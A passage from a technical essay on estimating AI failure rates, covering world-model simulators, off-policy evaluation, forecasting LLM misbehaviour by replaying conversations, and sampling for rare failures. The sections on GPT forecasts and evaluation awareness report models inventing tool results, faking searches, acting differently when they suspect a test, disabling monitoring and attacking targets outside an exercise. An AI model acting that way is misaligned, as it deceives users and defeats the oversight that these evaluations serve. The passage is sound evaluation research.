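The correlations compare policies, except for DreamTrue's, which compares 24 combinations of policy, task and visual setting with ten runs in each.

### Small errors that grow

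A world model starts from one real observation and builds on its own predictions. If it has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, only 37% of 100-step rollouts will be free of one. Each mistake also makes later ones more likely, because ordinary training has the model predict each step from a real history, whereas in a rollout it has to continue from a history that contains its own errors. This is called *compounding error*. When the policy also runs inside the model, it reacts to the wrong images and may take actions it would never take in reality.

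Davies and colleagues measured how image accuracy fell during rollouts that used recorded actions and lasted 61 to 105 seconds. Between the first and last few seconds, a version of PrimeSim trained on short clips lost 18.3 decibels of accuracy, so its squared pixel error grew roughly 68-fold. Training on complete episodes of its own predictions, with a memory that kept the first image, a sparse record of older frames and a dense record of recent ones, cut the loss to 6.0 decibels, or about a fourfold increase in error.

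Training a model on its own predictions can also teach it the wrong effects of commands. Suppose a recorded command closes the gripper on a cup, but in the model's prediction the cup has drifted two centimetres to the left. If training still rewards the model for showing the cup rise, it learns that a gripper can lift a cup without touching it. To try to avoid this, Jeon and colleagues move only one small step away from the recorded frames, and part of the time they use the recorded frames themselves.

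*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video models and concluded that, for a good forecast, following the robot's actions faithfully over a long rollout matters more than looking realistic in the short term.

### Invented successes

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, in which the gripper closes and the object rises. A model trained on them may show the object rising even when the gripper has missed. Yin and colleagues found that such "hallucinated success" was the most common error in the models they trained on data collected by people. Tu and colleagues checked how closely the motion in generated videos matched the robot's commands. The mismatch was almost the same on failed and successful runs for HF-WM, but 60% larger on failed runs for the best of the six other models.

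One remedy is to record more failures. Yin and colleagues let a robot play for up to eight hours without supervision. One AI model proposed tasks and another attempted them. The 30 hours of data they collected included many missed grasps, slips and collisions. With equal amounts of data, a model trained on robot play predicted missed grasps more accurately than one trained on human demonstrations.

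Tu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, instead altered recorded actions, for example by shifting the arm so that it would miss. No real video existed of what would have happened next, so they rewarded their models for producing physically plausible results. In a test by Li and colleagues with 160 altered sequences, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48% to 6%. However, rewarding plausibility doesn't teach a model how often each outcome happens, because a video of a cup slipping from the gripper and a video of it staying there can both look plausible.

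A policy trained inside a world model can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Yin and colleagues observed this with a model based on demonstrations, and the policy's success rate on the real robot fell. The risk depends on the quality of the model and probably on the amount of training. After a short period of training inside PrimeSim, a policy's success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and PrimeSim's estimates were within 1.6 points of those two rates. It is still safer to judge such a policy by trials outside the model it was trained in.

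### Correlation and failure rates

A correlation near 1 shows that the model gives higher scores to better policies, but the scores themselves can still be wrong. A model that predicted half the true failure rate for every policy would have a perfect correlation. Testing policies of very different quality also makes a high correlation easier to achieve, and those in the PrimeSim test had success rates from 29% to 85%.

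That test included a second video model, a general-purpose one adapted to LIBERO. Its correlation was high, at 0.91, but the best policy failed 33% of the time in this model, compared with 15% in LIBERO. The error was largest for the strongest policies, the ones a developer is most likely to deploy.

A world model can also estimate the overall failure rate closely while getting many individual runs wrong. Of the 240 runs in the DreamTrue test, 144 failed in the physics simulator and 143 failed in the world model. These totals are close because the world model's 23 wrong predictions nearly cancelled out: it wrongly predicted success in 12 runs and failure in 11. Ctrl-World, an earlier model, wrongly predicted success in 26 runs and failure in 13.

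As with an imperfect grader, the cancellation depends on how often the policy fails. DreamTrue showed failure in 91.7% of the runs that failed and in 11.5% of those that succeeded. If the same error rates held for a policy that fails 2% of the time, the model would show a failure rate of

0.917 × 0.02 + 0.115 × 0.98 = 0.131,

or 13%. A model that was almost exactly right on average for mediocre policies would overstate the failure rate of a good one more than sixfold.

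### Correcting the simulator with real trials

A tester can measure the simulator's average error with *paired trials*, each of which runs the same policy from the same start once in reality and once in the world model. Let *Y* be 1 if the real run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *S* be the same for the simulated run. For starts drawn at random from the mix of interest,

average of *Y* = average of *S* + average of (*Y* − *S*).

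Simulated runs are cheap, so the tester can estimate the first term on the right from a large number *N* of them. The second term needs real trials, but only a smaller number *n*. The corrected failure rate is

*f* = (mean of *S* over *N* simulated runs) + (mean of *Y* − *S* over *n* paired trials).

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. It has no systematic error, however bad the simulator is, as long as the paired trials are a random sample from the same mix of starts. If the two sets of runs are separate, its variance is

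Var(*S*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *S*)/*n*.

Suppose a policy fails in 55% of 2,000 simulated runs. The tester also makes 60 paired trials, in which the real robot fails 36 times and the simulated one 33 times. Both fail in 30 of them, so only the real robot fails in 6 and only the simulated one in 3. (That is close to Ctrl-World's rate of disagreement.) The correction is (6 − 3)/60, or 5 percentage points, and the corrected failure rate is 60%. Its standard error is

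√[0.55 × 0.45 / 2,000 + (9/60 − 0.05²) / 60] = 0.051.

The 60 real runs alone would have given a standard error of 0.063, and the tester would have needed 93 real runs to reach 0.051. The 2,000 simulated runs therefore save only 33 real ones. With as few disagreements as DreamTrue had, the standard error would be 0.041, which would take about 140 real runs without the simulated ones. But both disagreement rates come from replayed actions, and simulated outcomes would probably differ from real ones more often when a policy acts inside the model.

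With a bad enough simulator, the correction is less precise than ignoring the simulation. The tester can guard against this by giving the simulator a weight λ:

*f* = mean of *Y* + λ × (mean of *S* over the *N* runs − mean of *S* over the *n* paired trials).

A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 uses the real trials alone. When *N* is large, the best weight is close to the covariance of *Y* and *S* divided by the variance of *S*. In the example, it is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error from 0.051 to 0.046.

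The correction is specific to one policy and one mix of starting conditions. In the PrimeSim test, the second video model underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points and had smaller errors for weaker ones. A correction measured on an old policy could therefore be badly wrong for its successor.

Rare failures are even harder to estimate. If a policy fails once in 100 trials, 60 real runs have a 55% chance of containing no failures. If the paired simulated runs also all succeed, the measured correction is zero and the tester is left with the simulator's estimate. By the rule of three, failures that the simulator doesn't show could still occur in up to 5% of real runs.

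## Using records of one version to predict the next

Records of trials go out of date when the mix of contexts or the system changes. A simple correction can handle a new mix. Correcting for a new version of the system is harder, and for language models it is often better to run the new version on the old contexts instead.

### A changed mix of requests

If disputed requests rise from 10% to 30% of the total, the shop can predict the new failure rate of 4.3% from its old log, without any new trials. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of context *x* in the test distribution and *q*(*x*) its share in the deployment distribution. The new failure rate is

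Σ *q*(*x*) P(failure | *x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) × [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] × P(failure | *x*).

The right-hand side is an average over the old mix in which each trial carries a weight *w* = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). Here the weight is 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for a routine request and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for a disputed one. If the log holds 1,000 requests, with 9 failures on routine requests and 12 on disputed ones, the estimate is

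(9 × 0.78 + 12 × 3) / 1,000 = 0.043.

Unequal weights make the estimate less certain, because a few trials now count for a lot. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*,

ESS = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²,

which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) traces to work by Kong in the early 1990s. It equals the number of trials when all the weights are the same. For the shop it is 1,000² / (900 × 0.78² + 100 × 3²), or about 692.

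That number is a rule of thumb, and here it overstates the precision of the estimate. The formula assumes that outcomes vary equally in every context, but the disputed requests have both the large weights and most of the failures. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 1.0 percentage points, about the same as an estimate from 410 fresh requests from the new mix would have.

Reweighting also assumes that the failure probability within each context stays the same. Suppose the old disputes were about missing parcels and the new ones are about a faulty batch of kettles. Counting every old dispute three times predicts what would happen with three times as many disputes about missing parcels, but the system may fail at a different rate on disputes about kettles.

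Reweighting can't estimate the failure rate in contexts that nobody has tried. If no trial involved a gift card, *p*(*x*) is zero for gift cards and there is no record to reweight. Suppose gift cards make up 5% of next month's requests and the other 95% follow the new mix. The overall failure rate could then be anywhere from 4.1%, if the agent handles every gift card correctly, to 9.1%, if it fails on all of them.

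### A changed policy

When engineers change the agent but the requests stay the same, they can try to predict the new policy's results from the old policy's records. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*.

Say the old agent asks the customer a follow-up question in 80% of disputes, chosen at random, and decides at once in the other 20%. It fails 5% of the time after asking and 40% of the time when it decides at once, which averages 12%. The new version will ask in 95% of disputes and is otherwise identical. Old trials with a question now get a weight of 0.95/0.80 = 1.19, and those without get 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. In 1,000 old disputes there were 40 failures after a question and 80 without one, so the forecast for the new version is

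(40 × 1.19 + 80 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 0.068, or 6.8%.

The same reasoning works for longer runs. The probability of a whole run is a product of two sorts of terms: the chances that the environment responded as it did, and the chances that the policy acted as it did. The environment's terms are the same under both policies, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other. The weight of a run with *T* actions is therefore

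ρ = [π(*a*₁ | *o*₁) / β(*a*₁ | *o*₁)] × … × [π(*a*_T | *o*_T) / β(*a*_T | *o*_T)],

where β is the old policy, π is the new one, and *a* is the action taken after observing *o*. With *Y* = 1 for a failure, the estimated failure rate is the average of ρ*Y* over the log. Nobody needs a model of customers or couriers to calculate it.

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, extend this from the average to the whole distribution of outcomes. For any amount *c*, they estimate the probability that the outcome is at most *c* by

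*F*(*c*) = average of ρ × [1 if the run's outcome is at most *c*, otherwise 0].

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 old disputes cost the shop more than $100, 2 of them after a question and 8 without one. Under the new version, the chance of such a loss is (2 × 1.19 + 8 × 0.25)/1,000, or 0.44%, compared with 1% before. Repeating this for every amount gives the full curve, which can be used to calculate the median loss, the variance or the average of the worst cases. Chandak and colleagues express the uncertainty by calculating bounds at several points on the curve. They then fill the gaps using the fact that the curve never falls as *c* rises.

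The estimated curve is provably correct on average, even if the environment has hidden features. But the log must contain the old policy's action probabilities, and the old policy must have had a real chance of taking every action the new one might take.

### Why long runs defeat the method

The weights average 1, so the effective sample size is roughly the number of runs divided by the mean squared weight. When the weight is a product of factors, one per step, its mean square compounds from step to step. If each factor has a mean square of 1.1, whatever came before, the mean squared weight over 50 steps is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. A log of 10,000 runs then has an effective sample size of about 85, which falls below one if the runs are 100 steps long.

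A modest change in behaviour can raise the mean square of the ratio to 1.1. This happens, for example, if the old version chose one of two actions 50% of the time and the new version chooses it 66% of the time. A language model's action is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own ratio. If the mean square is only 1.01 per token, a reply of 500 tokens cuts the effective sample size by a factor of 145.

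Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used held-out records of 500 patients treated by doctors to assess treatment choices made with a language model. They capped the ratio at each step at 20, which affected 47% of the steps, but the effective sample size was still only 1.9, and one patient carried two thirds of the total weight. Capping reduces the variance but biases the estimate. Lee et al. also estimated the value of treatments with a learned model that doesn't use these weights, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how well the model fits.

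*Doubly robust* estimators combine a learned model with the weights. For a single decision, the estimate is the average of

*V*(*x*) + ρ × (*Y* − *Q*(*x*, *a*)),

where *Q* is the predicted failure probability of the action in the log and *V* is the average prediction over the actions the new policy might take. It is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. The idea is the same as correcting a simulator with paired trials. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a version for recorded runs of language-model agents, with a stand-in for ρ calculated from token probabilities. Another approach replaces the product with a single ratio, which compares how often the two policies reach a given state and take a given action there. The assessor then has to estimate that ratio.

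None of these methods can extract information from the weights about an action the old version never tried. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that if the old version never took an action in some state, collecting more of its records may not bring the estimate closer to the truth. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that the effective sample size may not reveal the problem. Suppose the new refund agent offers store credit in 30% of disputes, which the old one never did, and otherwise behaves exactly as before. Every old record gets the same weight, 0.7, so the effective sample size equals the full sample size, although the log contains nothing about 30% of the new agent's behaviour. The only sign of the gap is that the weights average 0.7 instead of 1, and rescaling them to average 1 removes it.

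### Replaying conversations with a new model

Off-policy evaluation developed around decisions that people can't freely try out, such as medical treatments. *Causal Judge Evaluation* notes that with language models, however, a developer can generate a new model's answers cheaply, and most of the expense is in grading them. Developers therefore often don't need to guess from old answers what a new model would do.

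Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
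4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a grading prompt for each, and use the measured rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The new model produces its own response, so the estimate needs no action weights and loses no effective sample size. But the simulation covers only one response, and everything before it comes from the old model. If the old refund agent asked a question and the customer answered, the new agent responds to that answer even though it might never have asked the question. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not improve the estimates much.

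The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample came from users who let OpenAI use their data, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. A language model graded the conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

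### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first asked whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They mainly compared it with OpenAI's existing test, "Challenging Prompts", which consists of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before and covers nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the existing test in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was right in 84% of changes that large.

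The gap is smaller than it looks because three of the existing test's six misses were on extremism. No version gave an unsafe answer to the challenging prompts on that topic, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the existing test scores 7 out of 10, compared with 9 out of 10 for the other method.

The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of behaviour and release. But some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so any method that is roughly right about which ones are common will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

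The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning contradicts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
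| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming unchanged rates. It scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average logarithmic score was slightly worse. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, so forecasters cannot use this difference to decide when to rely on the simulation.

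Stating facts that the model's own reasoning contradicts hurt the average score most. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behaviour would halve, but it rose by a fifth. The largest proportional error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted an 85% fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for the audit in step 3. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that the audit would have caught it in simulated conversations before that release. However, they showed this only afterwards, and for a single, fairly common behaviour. The method can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release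 by simulating deployment* (2026).

The GPT-5.4 predictions were not strictly forecasts either. The team registered a first set in March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April, still without looking at the real rates. After looking, they found errors in the figures for both rival methods. Correcting these errors made the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts less certain (the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047), and the team does not treat that result as confirmed.

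### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the conversations have changed or because the simulation differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by also running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment:

forecast / real rate = (GPT-5.4 on old conversations / GPT-5.4 on its own conversations) × (GPT-5.4 on its own conversations / real rate).

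In the first ratio on the right, the conversations differ but the model and the simulation are the same. In the second, the conversations come from the same deployment, so a difference between the rates suggests the simulation is the cause. If one error halves the rate and the other doubles it, they cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation generated responses through different software from the live service. They have since changed this.

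The change in conversations from one GPT-5 model to the next did limited damage to the predictions, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse old contexts. But these were successive versions of one product, and a new ability, such as making purchases, could bring in requests unlike any in the old log. Conversations also change while the model stays the same. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than it changed from one release to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. The most recent conversations are therefore probably the best ones to replay.

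OpenAI has since changed its forecasting method. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both cancel. In the GPT-5.4 study, this method would have improved the forecast for harassment but worsened the one for sexual content. For harassment, the simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54, much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, the same calculation gives 81, further from the real rate of 110.2 than the direct forecast of 92.1.

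The developer can also check the simulation before release by running the old model on its own conversations. For GPT-5.5, the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened, because step 5 requires the measurements to stay fixed and OpenAI had since changed the simulation too much.

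### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that a system behaves the same in tests as in use. A language model may behave differently if it can detect that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in each of six models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal states to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7.

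A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%, and another in which awareness that a model put into words had little effect on its behaviour. But OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that it can bias test results in either direction, because a model may behave well if it thinks someone is watching, or badly if it thinks nothing real is at stake.

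Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests. The measured failure rate is then

*r* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *r*) × (rate when it does not).

If the refund agent recognised half its tests and made no mistakes in those, the shop would measure 1.05% instead of 2.1%.

Replaying real conversations should keep *r* close to its value in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether a record came from a test. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of records from ordinary tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, many of them from users trying out the model or doing schoolwork. OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for simulated conversations. The model reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored in 62% to 76% of its alignment tests but only 0.12% of real conversations, and the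 rate in simulated conversations was close to the rate in real ones.

Results for a newer model are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, versus 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work.

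That awareness is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If Astra had behaved perfectly in those 9.6% of runs, and they were otherwise typical, its rate in the rest would be 0.070%, still about half of Sol's 0.135%. But the runs may not have been typical, since a model might suspect a test exactly when it sees a chance to misbehave. When OpenAI kept only tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Neither calculation can rule out awareness that the model never wrote down, and Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

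The problem was larger in tests that outsiders designed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found stated awareness in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, found a high rate of misbehaviour. In 60 of 499 simulated security exercises whose instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much that influenced its actions.

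### Simulated tools

A developer can't let an unreleased agent repeat past work on live systems, because it might delete files or send data to the wrong place. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

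To test the realism, the researchers showed a language model judge a real session and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, the judge would choose wrongly half the time. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra help, and 49.5% of the time with all of it. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so the 49.5% may somewhat overstate the realism. In the later simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the judge chose wrongly 42% and 42.6% of the time.

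A simulation's rates of misbehaviour matter more than how realistic it looks. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted a higher rate of serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.5 had shown, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff began using the model. Both results suggest that relative rates measured with simulated tools can hold with real ones, at least for coding within one company.

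Simulated tools cannot reveal faults in the real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents before release, simulating the responses of any tool that would change a record. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration, but they leave delays, stored data and side effects untested. If the refund shop tested a new agent this way, it could learn whether the agent decides to pay, but it would not learn that the payment system pays twice when the agent repeats a request after a delay.

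### Conversations from the public

Because outside auditors don't have a company's private conversations, Williams and colleagues tried the same method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

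For misaligned behaviour, the graders normally read the model's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. When the graders didn't have it, the average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

An auditor could therefore use old public conversations to tell a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to detect a 50% increase. OpenAI reported in a companion post that the forecasts were worst where current use differs most from WildChat, especially for technical and agentic misbehaviour. Reweighting could correct for topics that have become more common since 2024, but not for the long coding sessions that people now give to agents, because WildChat contains nothing comparable.

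## Measuring rare failures by sampling risky cases more often

Replaying ordinary conversations takes a great many of them when the failure is rare. If *n* ordinary trials each fail with probability *f*, the estimated failure rate has a relative standard error of

√[(1 − *f*) / (*n f*)].

To estimate a failure rate *f* with a relative standard error of 10%, the number of trials *n* must be about 100/*f*, which is enough to produce about 100 failures. An agent that fails once in 10,000 requests needs a million trials. For a failure with a probability of one in a billion, Yang, Mittal and colleagues put the number at about 100 billion in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

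When failures are rare, most trials succeed and add little information. A tester who knows where failures are likely can run more trials there, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. This method, called *importance sampling*, calculates weights the same way as when reweighting an old log, but the tester chooses the test distribution.

### How many trials to spend on risky cases

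Let *r*(*x*) be the failure probability in context *x*. As before, *q*(*x*) is the context's share of deployment, *p*(*x*) its share of the trials, and *w* = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) the weight of each trial. With *Y* = 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the average of *wY* is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate *f*, provided that *p*(*x*) is above zero wherever failures can happen. Its variance is

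[Σ *q*(*x*)² *r*(*x*) / *p*(*x*) − *f*²] / *n*.

Giving context *x* slightly more of the trials reduces the sum at the rate *q*(*x*)² *r*(*x*) / *p*(*x*)². At the best allocation this rate is equal for all contexts, because otherwise moving trials from one context to another would help. The best choice is therefore

*p*(*x*) proportional to *q*(*x*) × √*r*(*x*),

a rule that Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, prove for agents whose outcomes are partly random.

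Suppose the refund shop has improved its agent. Some requests, 1% of the total, are awkward, such as disputes about orders split over several parcels. The agent now fails on 10% of these and 0.001% of the rest, so its overall failure rate is 0.101%. The table shows how many trials the shop needs to estimate this rate with a relative standard error of 10%.

| Share of trials on the risky 1% of requests | Trials needed |
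|---|---|
| 1% (ordinary sampling) | 98,900 |
| 10% | 10,800 |
| 50% | 3,800 |
| 90% | 10,600 |
| 99% | 97,000 |

Splitting the trials evenly is almost exactly what the square-root rule recommends, and it needs 26 times fewer trials than ordinary sampling. Spending 99% of the trials on the risky requests, as in the last row, saves almost no trials, even though about 99% of failures happen on those requests. This is because a single failure among the few remaining trials would carry a weight of 99 and dominate the estimate.

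Sampling risky cases more often greatly reduces the number of trials needed only when failure rates differ sharply between contexts. The original agent failed on 1% of routine requests and 12% of disputed ones. For that agent, the best allocation puts 28% of the trials on disputes and needs only 27% fewer trials than ordinary sampling.

### Learning where the risk is

To make this calculation, the shop must already know which requests are risky. When failures are rare, an assessor trained on the agent's own record has almost no failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind, instead trained the assessor on records of earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. They already had these records from the agent's training.

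The idea was tested on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose. After training on about 300,000 attempts, the typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000.

Their method draws a starting condition at random and keeps it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. Otherwise it discards the condition without running the agent. The trials it keeps follow the square-root rule to the extent that the predictions are right. If the assessor overstates every probability by the same factor, the mix of trials stays the same, so the assessor has to learn which conditions are riskier than others, but not how often the final agent fails.

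The table gives the number of attempts needed to find a failure and to get a good estimate of the failure rate. The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. A good estimate here means one that falls within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

| Task | One failure: ordinary sampling | One failure: guided search | Good estimate: ordinary sampling | Good estimate: guided sampling |
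|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Finding one failure is much easier than measuring how often failures happen. The guided search picks the most dangerous-looking of many random starting conditions, so it can keep returning to one weak spot, while an estimate has to cover all the weak spots in known proportions. A search also doesn't provide a failure rate by itself. In the humanoid task, it found a failure about once in 33 attempts, which is more than 3,000 times the actual failure rate. Red-teaming, in which testers look for prompts that make a language model misbehave, has the same limitations.

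Uesato and colleagues also suggest guarding against a bad assessor by running ordinary sampling alongside the guided method. If the ordinary trials produce several failures, the tester uses their estimate, and otherwise uses the guided one. Even with a bad assessor, the tester then never needs more than about twice as many trials as with ordinary sampling alone. But this safeguard doesn't check the guided estimate when ordinary sampling finds no failures, which is when the tester relies on that estimate most.

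The method also assumes that weaker versions fail in ways related to how the final version fails. This assumption is plausible for a humanoid that gradually learns to balance, but less safe for language models, because a new version can fail in a new way, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking.

### Mapping the region where a system fails

An assessor can also use the results of earlier trials to help choose the next ones. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) do this in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* for a neural network that locates the runway in a picture from an aircraft's camera. A failure is a picture in which the network fails to find the runway. The tester varies the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, and a flight simulator draws the corresponding view.

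The *surrogate model*, a cheap stand-in for the system, is a *Gaussian process*. It fits a surface to the results so far and gives every untested point a predicted failure probability and a measure of uncertainty. Each round adds three tests:

1. One where the surrogate is most uncertain, to explore.
2. One near the predicted boundary between success and failure, where the predicted probability is about 50%.
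3. One drawn at random from the region where the surrogate predicts failure, with common flight conditions more likely to come up.

The first two choices also favour common conditions to begin with, but this preference fades as testing continues.

For a system that always gives the same result under the same conditions, the final estimate comes from the surrogate. The method lays a grid of 500 × 500 points over the two numbers, weights each point by how often such conditions occur in flight, and adds up the weights of the points where the surrogate predicts failure. This would wrongly give the refund agent a failure rate of zero, because no type of request fails more than half the time and a perfect surrogate would therefore classify every request as a success. For systems with random outcomes, Moss and colleagues instead draw the tests at random and take a weighted average of the real results,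 Σ*wY* / Σ*w*.

They report that the method gave more accurate estimates than standard sampling methods, with orders of magnitude fewer tests. It was already in use in 2023 to supplement the certification of machine-learning components for an autonomous cargo aircraft. But this test described a runway approach with just two numbers, and a customer's message can't be described that simply. A grid with 500 points per feature would need 125 million points for three features and 62.5 billion for four.

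### Splitting a failure into stages

Some failures happen only after a series of unlikely steps. *Multilevel splitting* estimates the probability of each step separately and multiplies:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(failure | last stage).

Suppose the refund agent pays a large fraudulent claim only if it believes a false story, then skips checking the courier's record, then decides to pay, and then splits the payment to stay under an approval limit. If each step has a 10% chance given the steps before it, the probability of failure is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

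The tester starts 3,600 runs, of which about 360 reach the first stage. She saves those 360 at that point and starts 3,600 new runs from copies of them, then repeats this for the other stages. The resulting 14,400 partial runs give a relative standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need a million complete runs to achieve the same error. The calculation assumes that all runs reaching a stage are equally likely to reach the next. If a few are much more likely to do so than the rest, the error is larger.

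Copying a run halfway through is possible in a simulator but not with a real customer. Every failure must also pass through each stage. If a software fault can trigger the payment at the first step, the product above omits failures that happen this way.

Text generation suits this approach because a program can copy an unfinished response and continue it in several ways. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method related to splitting, but without fixed stages. Suppose there are ten unfinished stories, each with a weight of 0.1, and nine look harmless while one looks ominous. The method replaces the nine with five stories drawn from among them, each with a weight of 0.18, and replaces the ominous one with five copies, each with a weight of 0.02. The total weight of each group stays the same, so the final estimate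 is unbiased even if the grouping is useless.

Poorly chosen groups can make this method less efficient than ordinary sampling. One test estimated how often a small story-writing model produced a toxic story, which happened about once in 80,000 attempts. Grouping unfinished stories by the model's internal states early on, and by a toxicity score later, made sampling 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone made it 0.38 times as efficient, and grouping at random made it 0.18 times as efficient. Even with the best grouping, an estimate from a single run of 14,336 samples was very uncertain, with a standard deviation larger than the probability itself.

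### Rare responses to a single prompt

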